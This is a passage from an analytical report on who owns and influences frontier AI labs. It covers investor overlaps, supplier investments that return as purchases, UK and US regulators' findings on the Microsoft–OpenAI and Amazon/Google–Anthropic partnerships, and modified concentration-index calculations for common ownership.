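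SoftBank's figure is the most reliable because SoftBank published it after making its last payment on October 1, according to the Chinese financial news item *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (每经网, 2026). Until Amazon pays the other $35 billion, the remaining owners' stakes may be slightly larger than the table shows. These percentages describe claims on profits, not votes, since the foundation controls OpenAI with well under half of the shares.

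Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes an alleged list of OpenAI shareholders from April 2026 that gave Microsoft 26.79 percent, the foundation 25.8 percent, SoftBank 11.66 percent, Amazon 4.66 percent and Nvidia 3.47 percent. But The VC Corner notes that the document is labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and "not an official disclosure". To keep 26.79 percent, Microsoft would have had to buy about $31 billion of shares in a round that had at most $9 billion left for it. The list also gives SoftBank a smaller stake than SoftBank reports. It is probably less accurate than the rougher estimates above, despite its two decimal places.

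### Labs inside larger companies

Alphabet and Meta own their labs outright, so the ownership table also needs to show who owns the parent companies. Shares with extra votes have long given Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together a majority at Alphabet. Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX the same way.

In 2026, SpaceX bought the lab xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and in June it sold its own shares to the public. AllMind puts that sale at $75 billion, or $86.25 billion including the banks' option to buy more shares, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. The new shareholders got roughly 4 to 5 percent of SpaceX. Earlier owners kept nearly all the rest, and they include xAI's former investors if SpaceX paid for the lab in shares. Siegler thought that Tesla, Musk's car company, was probably one of those investors.

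All these shareholders own a mixture of businesses. Someone who owns 1 percent of SpaceX also owns 1 percent of its rocket and satellite businesses, so the success of the Grok models matters less to them than Claude's success matters to an Anthropic shareholder. The same is true of Google's shareholders, because advertising earns much of the company's profit. The table should record the parent's stake in the lab separately from the shareholders' stakes in the parent.

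### Investors who own both OpenAI and Anthropic

Many purely financial investors have backed both of the largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, published in June 2026, analysed data from PitchBook, a company that tracks investments in startups. It found about 90 investors in both labs, which was 42 percent of OpenAI's investors and about a third of Anthropic's. They include venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital, Greylock and Founders Fund. Several had also invested in xAI.

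Other figures support the estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) counted roughly 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic. The 90 shared investors would be 39 percent of OpenAI's and 30 percent of Anthropic's. WIRED warned that its count might be too low because private investments are hard to trace. For example, PitchBook's list of OpenAI's investors left out Amazon.

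Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors. Startups share confidential plans with their investors and ask them for advice, which is awkward if the investor also advises a rival. Some firms still follow this practice. Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures have backed only OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures has backed only Anthropic.

Kyle Stanford, PitchBook's director of venture capital research, replied that any single investor's stake in such large companies is too small for the conflict to matter much. Small investors get less inside information and have less influence over a lab. The available numbers mostly support this. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, planned to put more than $200 million into Anthropic. At Anthropic's $380 billion valuation,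 $200 million would buy about 0.05 percent of the company. If all 90 shared investors had stakes of that size, together they would own less than 5 percent, a third of what Amazon owns.

Stanford's argument is weaker for the investors as a group. Some of the 90 surely own much more than 0.05 percent, and funds that all profit from both labs may want the same things without discussing them. But counting investors gives a small fund as much weight as Amazon, so the 42 percent figure doesn't measure the strength of this shared interest. The larger overlaps are among the suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both labs, and Google owns 13 percent of Anthropic and all of DeepMind. How much these stakes should add to the concentration index depends on their size and voting rights.

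### When an investment returns as purchases

A supplier that invests in a lab can get some of its money back as sales. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced Nvidia's $30 billion investment together with plans to use 5 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Nvidia's newest systems. Five gigawatts is more than two and a half times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia pays OpenAI for shares, OpenAI pays a cloud company for computers, and the cloud company pays Nvidia for chips.

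The loop makes the stake cheaper for Nvidia than for an ordinary investor. Suppose the whole $30 billion came back as chip sales that Nvidia would not otherwise have made. At a gross margin of 70 percent, those chips would cost $9 billion to produce, so Nvidia would have acquired $30 billion of shares for a net $9 billion. The real saving is smaller, because some of OpenAI's money goes to buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit. Nvidia also saves nothing on chips that OpenAI would have bought anyway with someone else's money.

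Most of the money that labs pay their suppliers comes from sources other than those suppliers' investments. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Longport puts Microsoft's entire investment in OpenAI at $13 billion. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft more than that in four months, so most of the money must come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Anthropic's contracts support the same conclusion, since its minimum payments to Google are nearly four times the roughly $33 billion that Google has invested.

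Some agreements tie investment directly to purchases. AMD promised to buy Anthropic's shares in stages as deliveries of its chips reached set targets, and Amazon's investment in OpenAI came with OpenAI's agreement to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic links investment and purchases most closely. Rijo found that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its equipment, at 9 percent interest in normal conditions, and that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. Counting the $42 billion as funds available for other suppliers would therefore overstate what Anthropic has to spend.

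The ownership table should therefore include a column for linked purchases, separate from the share of profits. These purchases also help explain why suppliers own so much of the labs. A chip or cloud company profits from what the lab buys from it as well as from its shares, so it can afford to pay more for those shares than a pension fund, which earns a return only if the shares do well.

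## Judging whether a stake or contract gives control

To judge how far an investor or supplier can direct a lab, the analyst has to read the terms of each stake or contract and work out what the company could make the lab do or stop it from doing. The size of a stake, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI or Amazon's in Anthropic, doesn't show this, and a supplier with no shares can have a great deal of power through a contract.

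| Term | What it lets the supplier do |
|---|---|
| Votes | Help choose directors and approve or reject major changes, such as a sale of the company |
| Board seat | Vote on strategy, budgets and who runs the lab |
| Observer seat | Hear the board's discussions without voting |
| Veto | Block certain decisions, without choosing what the lab does instead |
| Exclusive supply | Limit the lab's growth by limiting deliveries, since the lab can't buy elsewhere |
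| Right of first refusal | Take the lab's new orders before a rival can |
| Licence to the lab's technology | Sell the lab's models or build on them, sometimes in competition with the lab |
| Access to confidential information | See the lab's costs, customers and plans, and adjust its own products to match |
| Spending commitment | Count on the lab's business for years and make leaving expensive |

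The details of a term matter as much as its type. Most large investors can veto decisions that threaten their money, such as a change in the rights attached to their shares, but these vetoes give them little say over the business. A veto over which companies the lab may work with gives an investor far more control.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

Companies keep most of these terms confidential. The broadest view of them comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. In January 2024, the commission ordered all five companies to hand over their agreements and describe any influence over products, prices, hiring and boards. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies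 supplied documents until September 2024, so the study predates the largest contracts.

The partnerships gave the cloud companies equity and, in more than one case, a share of the lab's revenue. At least one also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another term required a lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so the lab couldn't release a new model on its own service first or attract customers there with a much better one. Such a contract limits how a lab competes even if the cloud company has no votes.

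The cloud companies also learned a lot about the labs. One received weekly revenue trends and updates on customers, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams. All three cloud companies develop models that may compete with the labs' models, so this information could be more useful to them than to an ordinary investor.

Spending commitments were already large, though far below today's. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, compared with at least $110 billion in its 2026 contract. Moving to another cloud can also take a long time. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. A lab that uses Amazon's Trainium chips would also have to rewrite some of its software to leave, because Amazon offers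 those chips only through its own cloud.

FTC staff named possible harms, such as cloud companies restricting other labs' access to computing, but did not decide whether the partnerships had harmed competition or whether any company had broken the law. They said that judging the possible harms would need evidence from companies outside the study. They also removed or anonymised confidential details, so readers often can't tell which partnership had a given term.

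In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the findings but objected to the discussion of future harms. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. That criticism of the predictions is fair, but it doesn't weaken the evidence on contract terms, which comes largely from the companies' own documents.

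### The UK decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, a legal question that the FTC staff did not address. UK merger law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and a controlling interest is full legal control. For example, a supplier has material influence if it can block a lab's deal with a rival, and de facto control if it can decide which deals the lab makes.

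The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. But the CMA could no longer act on that finding because the legal deadline had passed. When Microsoft first invested, the CMA's merger unit saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. The CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had later gained de facto control.

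It opened the case in December 2023, after a leadership crisis at OpenAI. On November 17, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

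The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. It also found that Altman, OpenAI's executives and its staff had each played an important part, and that Microsoft's views on the new board were not decisive. The short notice Microsoft received of Altman's dismissal is good evidence against control, since a company that determined OpenAI's policy would almost certainly have been involved in the decision to dismiss its chief executive.

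Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management. It once had the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board but never used it, and the 2023 contract left that right out. Microsoft later gained an observer seat, which it gave up after about seven months.

The evidence for control was stronger in computing and technology. Microsoft had long been OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on the lab. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The published decision leaves out too much to show whether Microsoft stopped it. The evidence against control was that OpenAI chose which models to develop, made a deal with Apple and sold a version of ChatGPT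 to Microsoft's business customers.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but later in the case gave examples of how Microsoft had used its power over important inputs. An analyst should therefore be careful with what either partner says about the relationship, since both have interests at stake.

New suppliers and investors helped decide the case because they made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, whose power came largely from that dependence. A threat to withhold computing capacity or money is weaker when the lab can get them elsewhere. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft and several outsiders, and obtained credit from a group of banks. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then pursue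 Stargate, a data centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

Those changes also showed that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's interests. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It stressed that this conclusion did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

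The result depended partly on timing. The companies announced the new computing terms only six weeks before the decision, and the CMA said it gave particular weight to recent developments. If the CMA had ruled a year earlier, the case for control would have been stronger, though Altman's dismissal would still have counted against it.

### How the contract has changed since

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract at least three times between the start of 2025 and April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The table combines the CMA's account with the terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) published. The API is the service developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

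| Date | Computing supply | Sale of models through the API | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft only | Azure only | exclusive, with exceptions such as AGI |
| January 2025 | right of first refusal on new capacity | Azure only | exclusive, with exceptions |
| October 2025 | no right of first refusal; OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Azure only, until AGI | exclusive until AGI; models and products covered through 2032 |
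| April 2026 | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" | any cloud, but Azure normally first | non-exclusive, through 2032 |

Microsoft has lost most of its power to keep OpenAI away from other companies, but it still has a large financial interest in OpenAI, including a stake of roughly a quarter and a share of revenue. Quartz (2026) reports that the revenue share is 20 percent, a rate the April revision left unchanged. The payments run through 2030 and stop earlier if they reach a total cap.

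By the CMA's reasoning, the case that Microsoft has de facto control over OpenAI is weaker now than it was in March 2025. Microsoft probably still has material influence, because OpenAI has promised to buy so much from it and normally has to release products on Azure first.

In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) cites evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In one email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS", Amazon's cloud. In other documents, Microsoft executives gave their views on OpenAI's board during the 2023 crisis, which fits the CMA's finding that they were consulted. The email is better evidence that Microsoft wanted to avoid losing a customer to a rival than that it directed OpenAI.

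### Amazon's position and the reviews elsewhere

Amazon has fewer formal rights over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI. It has no ordinary votes and, unlike Microsoft with OpenAI, it has never been Anthropic's only possible supplier. Amazon's influence comes from Anthropic's use of Amazon chips and from the customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud. The CMA closed its cases on Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google without taking action.

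Authorities elsewhere have mostly reached similar conclusions. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law. Germany's Federal Cartel Office decided that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI was not subject to merger control. Brazil's authority, CADE, reached the same conclusion in 2026 about deals between Microsoft and Mistral, Google and Character.AI, and Nvidia and Run:ai.

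Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI developer Inflection shows how much the answer can depend on local law. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and other key staff and licensed its technology, but didn't buy the company. The UK's CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's competition authority found that the deal didn't meet its thresholds for review. Brazil's CADE ordered a review under a special power to examine smaller deals, because it thought the arrangement was an acquisition in substance.

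### Influence built from many small ties

Vaithyanathan argues that these outcomes show a gap in the law. Merger control applies when a particular deal gives one company power over another. In AI, a supplier can gain influence gradually through a minority stake, a long computing contract and access to a lab's plans, none of which would count as control by itself. The same few suppliers can do this with several labs, and an authority that reviews one deal at a time may never assess the combined effect.

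Anthropic gets funding, computing and customers through Amazon, so a decision that Amazon strongly disliked could put all three at risk at once. Reviewers who assessed each tie separately would miss this combined risk.

But the UK case only partly supports her argument. The CMA looked at Microsoft's investment, computing supply and licence together, and its material influence test was broad enough to cover them. It couldn't act because it had let the 2019 deadline pass. A longer deadline, or a fresh review whenever a contract grows substantially, might help as much as a new definition of control. Contract revisions in 2025 and 2026 also ended two of the ties she cites from the CMA's decision, first the exclusive supply of computing and then the exclusive licence.

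The main objection to Vaithyanathan's argument, which she acknowledges, is that a broader test would also catch ordinary investment. Anthropic has hundreds of investors, and many of them own shares in its suppliers or rivals. Reviewing every such link would be slow and discourage investment in new labs. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), the law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy adds that a ban could backfire. If Microsoft couldn't invest in OpenAI, it might spend the money on its own models, leaving OpenAI with less to compete with.

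A test could exclude most ordinary investors by requiring both a sizeable stake and a large share of an essential input. It might cover, for example, a supplier that owned at least 10 percent of a lab and provided at least a quarter of its computing. Microsoft's tie to OpenAI met both conditions at the end of 2025, as did Amazon's to Anthropic. A venture capital fund with a 0.05 percent stake would be exempt, but so would SpaceX if it had no stake in Anthropic, even though it may supply more than a third of Anthropic's computing. Any fixed threshold would also give companies a reason to stay just below it.

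### How far antitrust can reach

US agencies can investigate Nvidia's conduct and acquisitions because it is an American company. This makes it a clear exception to Akimitsu's claim that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers of the supply chain. In 2022, Nvidia abandoned a $40 billion deal to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, after the FTC, the CMA and the European Commission all raised concerns.

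Antitrust authorities can also punish companies headquartered abroad. Jackson and Hogg describe a price-fixing cartel in ordinary memory chips (DRAM) that operated from 1998 to 2002. The United States fined Samsung $300 million and Hynix, now SK Hynix, $185 million, and some Samsung executives went to prison. The European Commission later fined nine companies a total of €331 million. Micron was also in the cartel but received immunity in Europe for reporting it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so authorities have already punished companies in one of the most concentrated layers of today's AI supply chain.

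China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia continue to supply customers on fair terms. According to Jackson and Hogg, China has reportedly opened a case over possible breaches of the approval conditions.

Antitrust is limited largely by what the law forbids. A company can lawfully hold a monopoly it gained by making a better product, and no court order could quickly create a second ASML. The threat to gallium supply comes from a government's export policy, which competition law is poorly suited to change. Akimitsu's claim is therefore convincing for minerals, partly right for lithography, and wrong for AI chips and memory.

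It would be hard to challenge even Nvidia for favouring labs in which it has invested. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC study, considers this possibility and notes that no public evidence suggests Nvidia has done so. Under a 2004 Supreme Court decision, *Verizon v. Trinko*, a plaintiff would have to show that Nvidia gave up profitable sales solely to harm competitors. That would be especially difficult during a shortage, when another lab would buy any chip Nvidia withheld.

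Cases can also take more than a decade. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over discounts that allegedly shut out AMD. The EU's highest court rejected that part of the case in 2024, after the market had shifted to different chips.

Current cases mostly concern access to users. In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend new WhatsApp terms that might exclude rival AI providers. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp's service for businesses while its investigation continued. Italy and Türkiye had taken similar steps. Temporary orders like these let an authority act long before a final judgment and could in principle also protect a lab's access to computers.

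Authorities have been slower to act on the labs' suppliers. Jackson and Hogg found no completed enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure as of 2025. The US FTC was reportedly examining Microsoft's AI and cloud practices, but Krishnamurthy wrote in May 2026 that it had filed no complaint over AI partnerships. The FTC wouldn't necessarily need to prove control, because the US merger guidelines also cover minority stakes.

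### A simple scale for grading ties

An analyst can draw on the legal tests to give each link between a supplier or investor and a lab one of three grades.

- **Control:** the company can decide the lab's commercial policy, through a majority of votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or a record of getting its way on major decisions.
- **Influence:** it can't decide the policy, but it can block commercial decisions or withdraw something that the lab couldn't replace within a year.
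- **None:** it has only ordinary investor protections, or a contract that the lab could replace within a year.

The one-year limit is arbitrary, but moving between clouds can take about that long. The table applies the scale to ties backed by reasonable public evidence.

| Tie | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | full ownership | control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | exclusive licence, main computing supplier | influence |
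| Microsoft and OpenAI, December 2026 | large stake, purchase commitments, first release on Azure | influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | computing, specialised chips and customers; no ordinary votes | influence |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | perhaps 38% of computing, on contracts with short notice periods | influence |
| Altimeter Capital and Anthropic | a planned stake of about 0.05%, no known special rights | none |

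The middle grade covers too wide a range of influence. Microsoft gets the same grade for 2025 and 2026, although it lost several important rights in between. An analyst can partly correct for this by recording whether the influence is strong or weak, but that adds another judgment people may disagree on. Even the CMA, which had access to internal documents, said there was no "bright line" between influence and control.

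Missing evidence is a more serious problem. If an analyst grades a tie "none" because the contract is secret, the industry will look more independent than it is, so ties with secret terms should be graded "unknown". Each grade also needs a date, because a contract revision can make the grade obsolete.

Finally, the scale measures power in only one direction. Bishop reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than either Xbox or search and advertising did. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI by cutting off its access to computers, but Microsoft would lose one of its largest sources of revenue, so the threat is less believable. The analyst should therefore also grade the lab's power over its supplier.

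## Adjusting the index for shared ownership

The modified HHI (MHHI) uses the same scale as the standard HHI but accounts for who profits from each lab and who controls it, as well as the lab's size. Two labs with a common owner can therefore count as something between one firm and two. The MHHI delta is the number of points this adjustment adds to the standard index. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, trace the MHHI to a 1986 paper on joint ventures by Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop. Most later work uses the version that Daniel O'Brien and Salop published in 2000, which covers any mix of profits and control.

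### How managers weigh a rival's profits

O'Brien and Salop assume that a lab's managers serve its owners, paying most attention to the owners with the most power, and that each owner cares about everything it owns. Their formula uses three quantities, with i standing for an owner and j and k for labs:

- sⱼ is lab j's market share, written as a fraction.
- βᵢₖ is owner i's share of lab k's profits.
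- γᵢⱼ is owner i's share of control over lab j.

An owner's income is its share of each lab's profits, added up over all the labs. The managers of lab j add up their owners' incomes, multiplying each by that owner's share of control. In the resulting sum, a dollar of lab k's profit counts for Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ, and a dollar of lab j's own profit counts for Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ. Dividing the first by the second gives the profit weight, which is the value that lab j's managers place on a dollar of lab k's profit compared with a dollar of their own:

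wⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ

Suppose two people each own half of lab A and have equal votes, and one of them also owns 20 percent of lab B. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. The weight is 0.2, so lab A's managers would give up a dollar of profit if doing so earned lab B more than five dollars. A weight of 0 means the managers ignore lab B, and a weight of 1 means they treat it as part of their own company.

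Turning these weights into an index requires a model of how the labs compete. O'Brien and Salop use the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price settles at the level that sells the total. When lab j produces more, the price falls for every lab. Its managers count the loss on their own sales in full and the loss on lab k's sales at the weight wⱼₖ. They stop expanding when these losses cancel the gain from selling one more unit, which happens when

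(P − cⱼ) / P = (sⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ sₖ) / ε

Here the sum covers the other labs, P is the price, cⱼ is lab j's cost of producing one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The left side is lab j's markup as a fraction of the price. Multiplying both sides by sⱼ and adding up all the labs gives the average markup on the left and, on the right, the MHHI divided by 10,000 × ε:

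MHHI = 10,000 × Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

When j and k are the same lab, the fraction in brackets is 1, and those terms add up to the standard HHI. The terms for different labs make up the MHHI delta. Every pair of labs appears twice, because lab A's managers may care about lab B more than lab B's managers care about lab A.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google and Anthropic are a useful test because Google owns part of Anthropic and all of a competing lab, Google DeepMind. The calculations below use the preliminary stakes in Anthropic that EconoTimes reported, 13.7 percent for Google and 14.7 percent for Amazon. Using the slightly smaller final stakes would change the results by less than 5 points.

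At the end of 2025, DeepMind had 25.8 percent of the five leading labs' computing power and Anthropic had 19.4 percent. Multiplying the unrounded shares gives about 0.0502, or 502 points. The MHHI delta for this pair is therefore 502 times the sum of the weight Google puts on Anthropic's profits and the weight Anthropic puts on DeepMind's.

If Google has no control over Anthropic, only the first weight matters. Google fully controls DeepMind and receives all its profits, so Google's weight on Anthropic equals its stake, 0.137. The stake adds 502 × 0.137, or 69 points, to the index.

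The second calculation gives every owner a share of control equal to its share of profits, an assumption that economists call proportional control. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own 12.6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and the calculation treats them as one owner. It also assumes that the other 59 percent belongs to investors so small that their squared stakes are close to zero. Anthropic's weight on DeepMind is then

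0.137 × 1 / (0.147² + 0.137² + 0.126²) = 0.137 / 0.0563 = 2.44

Adding Google's weight of 0.137 and multiplying by 502 gives about 1,290 points.

| Assumption | Google's weight on Anthropic | Anthropic's weight on DeepMind | Points added | Total score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Google's stake, no control | 0.137 | 0 | 69 | 2,288 | 4.4 |
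| Google's stake, proportional control | 0.137 | 2.44 | about 1,290 | about 3,510 | 2.8 |
| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 1,004 | 3,223 | 3.1 |

In the Cournot model with ε equal to 2, the average markup would be 11.1 percent of the price under separate ownership, 11.4 percent if Google's stake carried no control, and about 17.5 percent under proportional control.

### Why a partial stake can score higher than a merger

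Google's 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic adds more points to the index under proportional control than a full merger would, because Google keeps all of each dollar DeepMind earns but less than 14 cents of each dollar Anthropic earns. If Google had a say in running Anthropic, it would want Anthropic to sacrifice profits to help DeepMind. A full merger would remove this motive, because Google would own all of both labs.

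The assumption about small investors makes the result more extreme. They own 59 percent of Anthropic and would object strongly to such a sacrifice, but the formula gives them almost no influence because each controls so little. Of the three large owners that remain, only Google has a competing lab. If the other two stakes stayed the same, Google would need only about 4 percent of Anthropic for the weight on DeepMind to reach 1.

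Researchers use proportional control mainly because they have little evidence for any other rule. Backus and colleagues tried versions that gave large investors more or less influence, by raising each stake to the power of ½, 1, 2 or 3. For large American companies in 2017, the choice of power had little effect on the average weight but changed how often weights exceeded 1. The choice hardly matters for Anthropic, whose three largest stakes are so similar that the weight stays between 2.40 and 2.44. Whether Google has any control at all is more important.

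Measured by ordinary votes, Google has no control, so 69 points is the better estimate. If informal influence gave Google 5 percent of the control and the founders had the rest, the stake would add 267 points. It would add 464 points at 10 percent and 1,043 at 25 percent, which is slightly more than a merger would add. A tie graded "influence" could therefore add almost anything from 69 points to the equivalent of a merger.

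The formula also handles Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust badly. The trust elects most of the board but has no claim on profits, so it adds zero to both the numerator and the denominator. The result therefore depends only on the other owners, even if they have little control, and becomes zero divided by zero if the trust has all the control. O'Brien and Salop's model assumes that managers serve owners who want profit, so a body with another purpose doesn't fit into it.

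### Computing power as a stand-in for sales

The derivation requires shares of sales, for which shares of computing power are only a substitute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, which produce no immediate revenue. Labs can also earn different amounts from each chip. The 69 points are therefore an estimate of how Google's stake changes concentration in computing power, and the markups above are only illustrations.

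The estimate also depends on DeepMind's computing power and on which labs count as frontier labs. The stake would add 53 points if DeepMind's computing power were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and 83 if it were at the top. Counting only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would raise the figure to about 127, past the 100-point threshold in the US merger guidelines.

The Cournot model only roughly describes AI labs. It has some appeal because labs reserve computing capacity years in advance, which limits how much they can sell. But Claude and Gemini are different products whose developers set their prices. In such a market, the effect of shared ownership depends on how many customers leaving one product would choose the other.

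Suppose that 30 percent of the people who cancelled a Gemini subscription would switch to Claude, and that Anthropic earned $10 a month from each. Google would then recover 0.137 × 0.3 × $10, or about 41 cents a month, through its stake in Anthropic for each subscriber it lost. This would affect Google's pricing in the same way as an extra monthly cost of 41 cents per subscriber. If nobody switched between the two products, the stake would have no effect on Gemini's price, but the MHHI delta would still be 69 points.

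### A supplier with stakes in two labs

Amazon owns more of Anthropic than Google does and also has a stake in OpenAI, but these holdings add nothing to the five-lab index. A pair of labs contributes to the MHHI delta only if someone with control over one has a share of the other's profits. Google meets that condition because it controls DeepMind and owns part of Anthropic, whereas Amazon has no ordinary votes at Anthropic and no known control over OpenAI. Amazon also develops its own models, called Nova, so adding it to the list of labs would capture some of this interest.

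The MHHI leaves out non-voting stakes held by a supplier that doesn't run a lab, however large the stakes are and however much the labs need the supplier. If two equal labs rent all their computers from one company, which also owns 40 percent of each without votes, the standard HHI and the MHHI are both 5,000, even though that company could shut both labs down. Of the seven suppliers that bought non-voting shares in Anthropic's private sale, only Google runs one of the five labs, so the other six add nothing to the index.

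Assuming that control is proportional to ownership would give the shared owners of OpenAI and Anthropic a little weight. The stakes of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would together add about 46 points to the index with Amazon's present 1.8 percent of OpenAI, or about 132 if Amazon pays for its full 5.9 percent. The roughly 90 financial investors with money in both labs would probably matter less. If each owned 0.05 percent of each lab, they would add about a third of a point acting separately, or about 28 points acting as one investor.

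An analyst could try to fix the omission by treating a lab's dependence on a supplier as a form of control. SpaceX, for example, owns a competing lab, SpaceXAI, and has no known stake in Anthropic, but it may have supplied 38 percent of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. The following figures are only illustrative, because nobody has established how much control that dependence gives SpaceX.

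If SpaceX had 10 percent of the control over Anthropic and the founders had the other 90 percent, Anthropic's weight on SpaceXAI would be 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.126), or 0.88. Multiplying that by the two labs' computing shares gives 172 points. Counting the whole 38 percent as control would give 948 points, more than twice the 390 that a merger of the two labs would add.

The larger figure is not credible because SpaceX can't choose Anthropic's prices. It can threaten to end the contract, but it would lose its largest customer if it did. Any smaller share of control would be a guess, and the result would depend largely on it.

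The adjustment also fails for suppliers further up the chain. ASML has no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic and doesn't run a lab, so it would add nothing to the index however much control the analyst assigned it. The modified index measures whether competitors have reasons to compete less aggressively with one another, not whether they could all lose the same input. An analyst who wants to track dependence should report the labs' supplier overlap separately, alongside the MHHI.

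### What happened to airline fares

The MHHI assumes that owners' other investments affect what a company's managers do. The best-known evidence comes from US airlines, where the same large fund managers often own shares in several competitors. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018) treated each route between two airports as a separate market. It calculated the MHHI delta for each route and quarter from 2001 to 2014, then tested whether fares on a route rose when its delta did.

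They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a large effect for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4 percent in 2015. The number of passengers fell as common ownership rose. This counts against one alternative explanation, that investors had bought into airlines whose routes were about to become more popular, because rising demand would have brought more passengers.

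A second test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. It combined two large sets of airline shares, which overlapped more on some routes than on others. Airline shares were a small part of either portfolio, so BlackRock is unlikely to have made the purchase because of expected fares. Azar and colleagues compared how fares changed after the purchase on the more and less affected routes. Their results implied that common ownership as a whole had raised fares by 10 to 12 percent, and the purchase itself by about half a percent.

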